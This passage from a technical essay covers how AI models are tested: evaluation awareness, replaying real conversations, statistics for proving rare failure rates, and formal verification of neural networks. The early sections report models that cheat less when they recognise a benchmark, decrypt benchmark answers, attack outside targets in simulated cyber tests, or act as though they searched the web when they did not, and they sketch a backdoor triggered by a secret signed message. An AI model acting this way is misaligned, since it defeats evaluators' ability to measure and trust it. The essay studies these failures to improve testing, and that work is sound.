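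Newer models more often say that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra said it was aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Anthropic had drawn a similar conclusion in 2025. Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was in a test (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

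### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, treats recognition and its effect on behaviour as separate questions. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the experiment closest to our pair of samples. Models were given a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice tested only this change and calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark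 task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, so its low cheating rate on planted traps may partly reflect an ability to recognise them.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and compared tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong.

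The last result does not by itself show a violation of our requirement, because a description of what the test measures reveals what the evaluators want as well as the fact that the model is being tested. But the experiment suggests that a model's guess about a test's purpose can matter more than whether it notices the test. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

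Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute raise the possibility that a model can look more dangerous than it is because it recognises a test. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its reasoning often addressed whether the environment was a simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, these runs are much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. The institute had not established whether this was the case when OpenAI published the results.

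When a model recognises a test, the result can also misrepresent its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, then decrypted the answers instead of researching them.

Other results suggest small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two conditions. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated awareness of being tested much more often than earlier models did, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

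Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which Claude Mythos 5.2's internal representation of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. It found such cases in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that this figure doesn't show the direction or size of any change in behaviour. A model might recognise a test and choose a safer action, a riskier one, or the same action for a different reason.

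One way to measure the effect is to edit the model's reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes a 2025 experiment in which covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed statements about being tested, and less common when they added them. The model may still recognise the test after the statements are removed, so the experiment could understate the effect. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never stated any awareness of being tested in tests of agent misbehaviour. A monitor that reads only the text would miss any unstated awareness that affected such models' behaviour.

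### Recording what a model does when nobody is testing it

Comparing a model's behaviour when it is and isn't being tested requires a record of both, so even the untested runs must be logged. A language model's output depends on its input, its state and its random numbers, so a log kept elsewhere has no effect if it changes none of these. This non-interference assumption fails if the model can find out about the log, for example by reading the company's monitoring policy. The comparison then covers only logged runs with and without other cues, and behaviour without any log remains unknown.

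For the untested condition, Hsu and Arnesen used records of what models did in ordinary deployment. Those decisions were comparable to the test decisions but not identical, so part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

Williams and colleagues reduce this problem by replaying real conversations. They cut a recorded conversation off after a user's message and have a new model write the next response. Because the input comes from real use, it contains few signs that the model is being tested. In the same classification test as before, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the replayed runs as evaluations, almost the same share as for real use. It could barely distinguish the two, though another classifier might do better.

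The method also produces forecasts that a company can check after release. Across three GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real system.

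Replay is harder for agents because files and websites change after the original run. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, giving it aids that included the original run, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses. A judge then picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The figure for Astra was 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Other models had produced that traffic, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but Astra may have noticed flaws in the imitation.

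Outside researchers rarely have access to private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from the public dataset WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

Another proposal is to change the model's internal state during the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of Python annotation, only when it recognised an evaluation. Adding a particular vector to its activations made it behave during tests as it would in deployment. The researchers could check this because they had chosen the deployed behaviour. For an ordinary model, evaluators would need records from real use to know whether the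 altered model behaves like the deployed one.

Even a perfect replay covers only the conversations that someone kept. For privacy and technical reasons, the ChatGPT data excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. A model that misbehaved only in temporary chats would have passed. A replay can also miss failures triggered by rare cues. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

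Testers may be unable to reproduce some cues. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to misbehave only after a message digitally signed with a secret key. Testers without the key cannot write such a message, and no existing log contains one. The pair of runs that would refute the requirement therefore cannot exist until the attacker sends the message.

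## A failure rate below one in a million

A sample of outputs could make it implausible that an assistant behaves the same with and without a cue, but could not strictly refute it. The same is true of claims about failure rates. Suppose a company requires that fewer than one in a million of its assistant's emails go to the wrong person. Every finite record of successes and failures is possible at every rate strictly between 0 and 1, so no record rules out any of these rates. By the definitions used so far, no record can confirm or refute the requirement.

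Engineers still need to make such claims. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes reliability as the probability that a system provides the required service without failure during future use, under stated conditions. We can test such a claim only if we accept some chance of error.

### Confirmation with a bounded chance of error

Genin and Kelly call a hypothesis H verifiable in chance if, for every error bound α above zero, there is a series of tests, one for each number of trials n, with two features:

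- If H is false, each test concludes H with probability at most α.
- If H is true, the probability that the test concludes H approaches 1 as n grows.

The tester first chooses a limit on the chance of error, say 5%, and then uses a method that meets it. The earlier definition required a single method that never errs.

The bound applies to each test separately, so a tester who checks the results after every trial could still eventually make an error. Genin and Kelly also define a stronger version, in which the error probabilities of all the tests add up to at most α. If H is true, the method must also settle on H permanently with probability 1.

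### The weak topology

Suppose a coin lands on "failure" with an unknown probability p, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The basic open sets are the ranges a < p < b. A hypothesis about p is open if, whenever it is true of some rate, it is also true of all rates close enough to that one.

| Hypothesis | Topology | What trials can do |
|---|---|---|
| p is below one in a million | open | confirm |
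| p is at most one in a million | closed | refute |
| p is zero | closed | refute |
| p is above zero | open | confirm |
| p is exactly one half | closed | refute |

"Below one in a million" is open even though it includes zero, because every possible rate close to zero is also below one in a million. "The rate is zero" is not open, because the rates 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and so on come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. A single failure refutes it with certainty, but no number of successes can confirm it, even with a 5% chance of error. (A method can still settle on it in the limit, by assuming a rate of zero until a failure occurs.)

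For trials with more than two outcomes, each point of the space is a probability distribution over the outcomes. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to a distribution μ if the probability of A converges to μ(A) for every region A whose boundary has probability zero under μ. The weak topology is the one in which sequences converge in this sense. For the coin, two distributions are close in this topology when their values of p are close.

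Genin and Kelly's theorem is that a hypothesis is statistically verifiable, in either the weaker or the stronger sense, exactly when it is open in the weak topology. The theorem has these conditions:

- The trials are independent and all follow the same distribution.
- Some measure of distance defines the topology of the possible outcomes.
- This topology has a countable list of basic open sets, and under every distribution in question, an outcome falls on the boundary of any of them with probability zero.

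The last condition ensures that a tester can tell which region an outcome belongs to. An outcome exactly on a boundary might never be measured precisely enough to classify. Outcomes such as "success" and "failure" have no boundaries, so the coin meets the condition automatically.

A verifiable hypothesis must be open. To see why, suppose H is true at p but false at rates arbitrarily close to p. If a series of tests verifies H, then for some n, the test on n trials concludes H at p with a probability above α. That probability varies continuously with the rate, so it is also above α at some nearby rate where H is false. This breaks the requirement that the probability of wrongly concluding H be at most α.

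For the other direction, Genin and Kelly construct a test for hypotheses of the form "the probability of this outcome is above b". The test accepts the hypothesis once the observed share of the outcome exceeds b by a margin that shrinks as the sample size n grows. Every open set can be built from such hypotheses by finite "and" and countable "or", which both preserve verifiability, so every open set is verifiable.

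This test works for any b, but it is extremely slow for rare failures. If we apply it to "more than 999,999 in a million emails succeed" with α = 5%, it needs about 33 trillion trials without a failure. A test designed for rare failures needs about three million.

No such test can settle some causal claims. In the invoice example, the assistant paid without asking in 20% of runs without the cue and 8% of runs with it. Even if these are the true rates, the cue may have prevented payment in 12% of cases and changed nothing else, or prevented it in 20% and caused it in another 8%. Both possibilities produce the same rates. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that any assumption that would generally let us infer such facts from experimental rates cannot itself be verified statistically.

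### Counting trials

If the true failure rate is one in a million or higher, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is at most (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n ≈ 3.0 million. If testers set the number of trials at 3.0 million in advance and then see no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Here, 95% confidence means that an assistant that misses the requirement would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the conclusion has a 95% probability of being true.

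A test that tolerates some failures has to be longer:

| Failures allowed | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 10.0 million |

The testers must choose a row before they start. If they plan for no failures but extend the test to 4.7 million trials if they see one, an assistant with a failure rate of exactly one in a million passes about 7.6% of the time.

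The shortest test also fails many systems that meet the limit. An assistant with half the permitted failure rate gets through 3.0 million trials without a failure only 22% of the time. One with a tenth of the permitted rate does so 74% of the time. A company that expects its system's failure rate to be only slightly below the limit therefore needs a longer test that allows more failures.

### From one step to a long task

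An agent may take a thousand steps to finish a task, and one wrong step can ruin the task. If each step fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million and n is 1,000, this is about one in a thousand. To keep the task's failure rate below one in a million, the rate per step must be below about one in a billion. Showing this takes 3.0 billion steps, or 3.0 million complete tasks, without a failure.

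A rare failure can become likely when many people use a model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in a million. On average it gives one harmful answer a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

### Aircraft software and the limits of testing

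Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit fails about once every ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

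These requirements are not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Finding and repairing faults during the test does not help enough, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer to find. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated time between failures rose by a factor of 3.7 while the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the old version's failure-free hours do not automatically count for the new one. Replacing one version of a language model with another creates the same problem.

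Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Many uses of language models resemble this exception, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. A large developer could run three million short conversations, but not three million tasks that each take an agent a day. Testers must also check every answer, which may take longer than producing it.

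### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. Drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

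Most of the evidence has since come from commercial service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. It counted 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect of human drivers over the same distance in those cities. Serious injuries are common enough for this to be strong evidence of an improvement. For deaths alone, the distance was less than half the 275 million miles required, and a single death would raise that to about 435 million. The total also combines several versions of the software, so it doesn't measure how reliable the latest version is.

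### Forecasts from smaller samples

Researchers have looked for ways to study rare language model behaviour without running millions of trials. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability p that one sampled reply shows the behaviour. A query that gets a harmless reply once may still have a p of one in a thousand, so p is more informative than a single pass or fail.

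The method converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates the logarithm of n to the score that one query in n exceeds. Extending the line can forecast the worst of 100,000 queries from a sample of 1,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their sample sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one particular sentence, whose probability can be extremely small.

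Another approach is to make the failure more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful replies more often. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose 200 of 500 replies are harmful, and each of these is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 200/(500 × 1,000), or four in ten thousand. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Some estimates were as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but direct sampling used only 10,000 replies per query, too few to check rates far below one in ten thousand.

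The altered model may also fail in only some of the ways the original does, which usually makes the estimate too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods reproduce a model's real failures. They generated a billion replies to 20 prompts from a small Qwen model and checked them for seven behaviours, such as swearing. They then tested the methods on 21 prompt-behaviour pairs with rates between one in ten and one in 100,000. No method reproduced the failures faithfully while using little compute. Prompting the model to misbehave took little compute but gave unrepresentative examples. Training it on real examples eventually gave better ones, but the researchers first had to find those real examples by ordinary sampling.

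In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) sample more heavily from inputs on which a model tends to fail. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that failures clustered. In one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million uniformly chosen samples. By learning where failures cluster, Kim and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 156, though for models that fail more often than one time in 100,000.

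A fourth method divides a rare event into steps. If one prompt in ten leads to a fairly long reply, and one in ten of those leads to a much longer one, six such steps reach a one-in-a-million event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies. Some estimates needed only 200 evaluations. A mathematical procedure generated the prompts by choosing tokens at random, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

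The most direct evidence about real use comes from Williams and colleagues, who replayed conversations to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, but replay gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

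A developer can use these methods to learn which failures to look for and to estimate how common they are. None of the methods yet replaces three million trials as evidence that a failure rate is below one in a million in real use, because nobody has checked their forecasts against real use at such low rates.

### When the trial count misleads

The figure of three million assumes the trials are independent. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in a million and never on any other. Testers pick 3,000 prompts at random and run each 1,000 times, which makes three million trials. The chance that they picked a bad prompt is about 0.3%, so this model passes 99.7% of the time instead of the 5% expected if trials were independent. The clusters that Kim and colleagues found suggest this is a realistic danger. For failures of this kind, testers should count different prompts, not runs.

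A failure rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. If 1% of users start asking a new kind of question on which the assistant fails once in a thousand times, the overall rate rises by ten in a million. Even small changes in wording can raise the rate. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

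The way people use a model changes even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within a single release than between successive releases, though updates to instructions during each release may partly explain this. A sample from one month may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

A judge also has to recognise each failure. If the judge detects only half of them, three million trials without a detected failure support only the claim that the rate is below two in a million, and testers need six million to support a claim of below one in a million. If the judge can never detect some kind of failure, no number of trials is enough. Comparing forecasts with later results doesn't reveal this problem when both use the same judge, as they did for Williams and colleagues. As with rare leaks, most of what a judge flags may be harmless,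 but people have to review it all because even one real failure would change the result.

Finally, the arithmetic assumes that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, an attacker who sends it 30,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding. Attackers can also search for better queries and share them. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's replies. An adaptive attacker needs only one input that works, however rare it is in ordinary use, and three million random trials may easily miss it.

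## A neural network that must be correct on every input in a region

Someone who has all of a neural network's weights can sometimes check every input in a region, even if there are infinitely many, whereas someone who can only run trials cannot. This is the main exception to the rule that a finite observation cannot confirm a claim about all cases.

### Compact sets

"The output f(x) is acceptable for every input x" is an infinite conjunction, with one statement for each input. Such conjunctions often cannot be confirmed, but this problem does not arise if the inputs form a compact set. A set K is compact if every collection of open sets that covers K contains a finite subcollection that also covers K.

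Suppose K is compact, f is continuous, and the acceptable outputs form an open set U. If f(x) lies in U, we can confirm this from a sufficiently precise description of x, and the same description fits every input close enough to x. So if the claim that f(x) lies in U for every x in K is true, each x in K has a neighbourhood on which the output stays in U. Because K is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and checking them confirms the claim for all of K.

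A box of real numbers that includes its edges is compact, but the set of natural numbers is not, because the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on cover it and no finite number of them does. A search for a natural number with some property may therefore run forever. *Topology of Data Types* notes that we can avoid this problem by placing the natural numbers inside a larger, compact set that a program can search. For logs, the runs "n ticks, then a send, then ticks forever" behave like the natural numbers. They converge to the run that only ticks, and adding that run makes the set compact.

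The space of all infinite traces is compact because there are only six kinds of event. Any property decidable by observation is therefore settled within some fixed number of events. The prefixes that settle it cover all traces, so by compactness finitely many of them are enough to cover all traces, and the length of the longest is the fixed number. The clock assumption removes this guarantee, because the traces in which the clock never stops do not form a compact set. On those traces, "the assistant sends before the hundredth tick" is decidable, but no fixed number of events always settles it, because any number of requests may arrive before then.

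### Searching all infinite sequences

*Seemingly impossible functional programs* (Escardó, 2007) presents programs that search all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s in finite time. Ulrich Berger wrote the first of them in 1990. The search takes a program, p, that must answer "yes" or "no" for every infinite sequence, and determines whether p ever answers "no".

Berger's program builds a candidate counterexample bit by bit. It sets the first bit to 0 if p returns "no" on some sequence beginning with 0, and to 1 otherwise, and it chooses the later bits in the same way. If any counterexample exists, the candidate is one, so the program only has to run p on the candidate. If p returns "no", the candidate is a counterexample, and if p returns "yes", there is none.

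The search ends even though choosing the first bit requires another search, of all sequences that begin with 0. The program computes a bit only when p reads it, and p has one bit fewer left to read in each smaller search. The smaller searches stop when p can return a result without reading any more bits.

The argument needs a limit on how many bits p reads. Roberto Zunino explains in *Seemingly impossible Haskell programs* (2007) that such a limit exists and depends only on p. If there were no limit, infinitely many prefixes would leave p still reading, and infinitely many of these would share the same first bit. Among those, infinitely many would share the same second bit, and so on. The resulting infinite sequence would keep p reading forever, which contradicts the fact that p answers on every sequence.

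For example, suppose p answers "yes" if the first bit is 0, and otherwise reads two more bits and answers "yes" only if they are equal. Every infinite sequence of bits starts with one of the five prefixes 0, 100, 101, 110 and 111, and p answers "no" on 101 and 110.

The limit can be too large to be useful, since a program that reads 100 bits may distinguish 2^100 prefixes. *Seemingly impossible constructive proofs* (Escardó, 2014) gives more examples of infinite sets for which one can settle every such yes-or-no question.

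### Why a record of past answers is not enough

Berger's program runs p on inputs of its own choice, without looking at p's code, and supplies each bit only when p requests it. If p answers after reading a single 0, that one run determines its answer for every sequence beginning with 0. A record that lists only inputs and answers does not show which bits p ignored, so even after a million "yes" answers, p could still answer "no" on the next sequence.

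Suppose a network gave a positive output on each of a million recorded inputs from a region. These records don't establish that its output is positive throughout the region, because another continuous function gives the same outputs on those inputs but drops below zero between two of them. To rule out such a drop, we need to know how the network behaves between the recorded inputs, for example how fast its output can change, which we can calculate from the weights.

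### A small network worked by intervals

Take the network

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. We can think of f as the lead of one score over another, such as "turn" over "do nothing" in a system that warns pilots. The system recommends turning when f is positive. We want to prove that f is positive whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3.

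Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. On this box, x + y lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and x − y lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The smallest difference these ranges allow is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so this calculation shows only that f is at least 0.

We split the range of x in half. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, x + y is at least 0.5 and x − y is at most 0.4, so f is at least 0.1. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, the bounds are 0.6 and 0.5, so f is again at least 0.1. Together, the two calculations prove that f is positive at every point of the box.

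In general, on a cell where x runs from a to a + w and y can be as low as 0.1, the lower bound is (a + 0.1) − (a + w − 0.1) = 0.2 − w. Finer divisions give better bounds:

| Cells | Width of each in x | Proved lower bound for f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.199 |

The true minimum is 0.2, but this method never proves "f is at least 0.2", because every cell has some width.

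### Strict and non-strict thresholds

Simplifying f does prove it. Since x + y and x − y are positive throughout the box, f equals (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y, which is at least 0.2. Interval arithmetic doesn't give this bound because it lets the two occurrences of x vary independently.

The exact proof works only if we know the weights exactly. If we know f only to some precision, however high, the true function might be slightly lower than 2y and fall below 0.2 at the edge of the box. The claim "f is greater than 0.19" doesn't have this problem, because every function that differs from f by less than 0.01 everywhere on the box also satisfies it.

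The reason is that the numbers greater than 0.19 form an open set and the numbers that are at least 0.2 form a closed set. On a compact region, "f is greater than c everywhere" is confirmable and "f is at least c everywhere" is refutable. If f is below c at some point, it is below c on a small cell around that point, and interval arithmetic shows this once the cell is small enough. If the minimum of f is exactly c, the first claim is false and the second is true, but approximate calculation cannot establish either fact.

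An engineer who needs outputs of at least 0.2 should therefore train the network to keep its outputs some margin above 0.2, then prove that they are strictly greater than 0.2, which implies the requirement. A verifier may be able to confirm a network that meets a requirement with a margin but not one that only just meets it.

### Domain theory for neural networks

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) develops the interval method into a general theory that draws on Abbas Edalat's domain-theoretic calculus. In this theory, an information state is a compact set of possible values, such as an interval or a box. A smaller set contains more information, and a single point represents complete information.

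Every continuous function f has a best interval version, which maps each box of inputs to the smallest box containing all of f's outputs on it. For the whole box in our example, the best version gives [0.2, 0.6], while interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.8]. Any method whose answer always contains the best one is sound. Splitting the box repeatedly shrinks the interval arithmetic answer towards the best one, from [0, 0.8] to [0.1, 0.7] and then to [0.15, 0.65].

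These approximations eventually fit inside a target interval if the best answer lies in the target's interior. The interval from 0 to 1 meets this condition, but an interval starting at exactly 0.2 does not. Zhou and colleagues give a similar example, in which the intervals from −2⁻ⁿ to 1 + 2⁻ⁿ converge to the interval from 0 to 1 but none lies inside the interval from 0 to 2.

A collection of compact sets is robust if each member can be enlarged by some small distance in every direction and every compact set inside the enlargement still belongs to the collection. Moggi and colleagues proved that on a compact space the robust collections are exactly the open sets of the Scott topology. A conclusion about a set of values can therefore be confirmed from finite approximations exactly when it still holds after any sufficiently small disturbance of that set.

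A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. If it is continuous, it must give the same class everywhere in a connected region, because it cannot jump from one class to another. Zhou and colleagues prove that any robust approximation of a classifier with at least two classes must leave some inputs undecided. For example, if a classifier gives class 1 for numbers up to zero and class 2 for numbers above zero, its best robust approximation answers "class 1 or class 2" at exactly zero. A verifier must therefore sometimes answer "unknown", just as a monitor must sometimes answer "not yet known". In typical applications, the best approximation is undecided only on a set of zero volume, but practical methods leave more inputs undecided.

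Zhou and colleagues also calculate how fast a network's output can change. A Lipschitz constant L guarantees that if no input changes by more than r, the output changes by at most Lr. ReLU has no ordinary derivative at zero, so they use Edalat's generalised derivative, which at that point is the interval from 0 to 1. On our box neither ReLU reaches zero, and f = 2y, so L is 2. At the centre, f(0.5, 0.2) = 0.4, and no input in the box differs from its central value by more than 0.1. A log could supply the value at the centre but not L. Together they prove that f is at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 throughout the box.

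If the winning class leads every other class by at least g, and L is a Lipschitz constant for all these leads, the classification cannot change while every input stays within g/L of its original value. Underestimating L would give false assurance, while overestimating it only shrinks the guaranteed region. Computing the exact constant for ReLU networks is NP-hard, and even approximating it well is hard. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing methods either scale to large networks or are proven valid, but not both. Their own method is proven valid but does not scale to large networks, and its software rounds every interval outwards so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. They argue that such slow methods are still needed to check the fast ones, some of which give wrong answers even on small networks.

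### From collision avoidance to larger networks

The best-known early test of network verification was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each advisory. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test of ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each.

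Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools again settled all 186 properties. The tools proved 139 of them true and found inputs on which the network violated the other 47.

Like our example, the best tools compute bounds for the whole region and split it when the bounds are too loose, but they improve on the method in two ways. They track how each neuron depends on the inputs, so they don't treat the two occurrences of x as independent. They can also split on whether a particular ReLU is active instead of dividing the inputs. Halving each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 cells, but halving each input of an image classifier with 150,528 inputs gives 2^150,528.

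The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on five of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, which classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
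| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers use the same attention mechanism as language models, which is harder to bound than ReLU. A language model with seven billion parameters is about fifty times as large as VGG-16.

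No tool is likely to be fast on every network, because such a tool would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly. One benchmark translates logical formulas into ReLU networks, so that each network has an input of a certain kind exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. One such image classifier was right on 83.5% of test images, and α,β-CROWN proved that it stayed right under all small changes to the pixels for 66.0%. For a wider version of the network, 14.3% of verification attempts were still unfinished at the 1,000-second limit.

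A verifier can also prove relational requirements, which compare a network's outputs on two inputs, by examining two copies of the network together. No finite set of paired runs can confirm, for example, that a model treats all matching inputs alike. The NN4Sys benchmark includes the relational requirement that a larger input always give a larger output, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of the benchmark's properties.

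### Errors in the verifiers

A reported proof can be wrong if the program that produced it is unsound. SobolBox, another competitor, treats the network as a black box, estimates the range of outputs from samples and reports a property as proved if that range contains no violation. In 2025 it reported proofs for 795 of safeNLP's 1,080 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080, so at least 362 of SobolBox's proofs were wrong. A range estimated from samples can miss outputs that a true bound would include.

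More careful tools also make mistakes. In 2025, CORA reported proofs for 18 of the 50 problems in a benchmark called SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12, although every problem had a hidden counterexample. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This result needs checking, because ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark also rarely exposes a false proof, because its designers had removed most problems with counterexamples.

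Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the two rounded differently. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that missed the threshold for a violation by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output misses the threshold by at most 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

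### What the region leaves out

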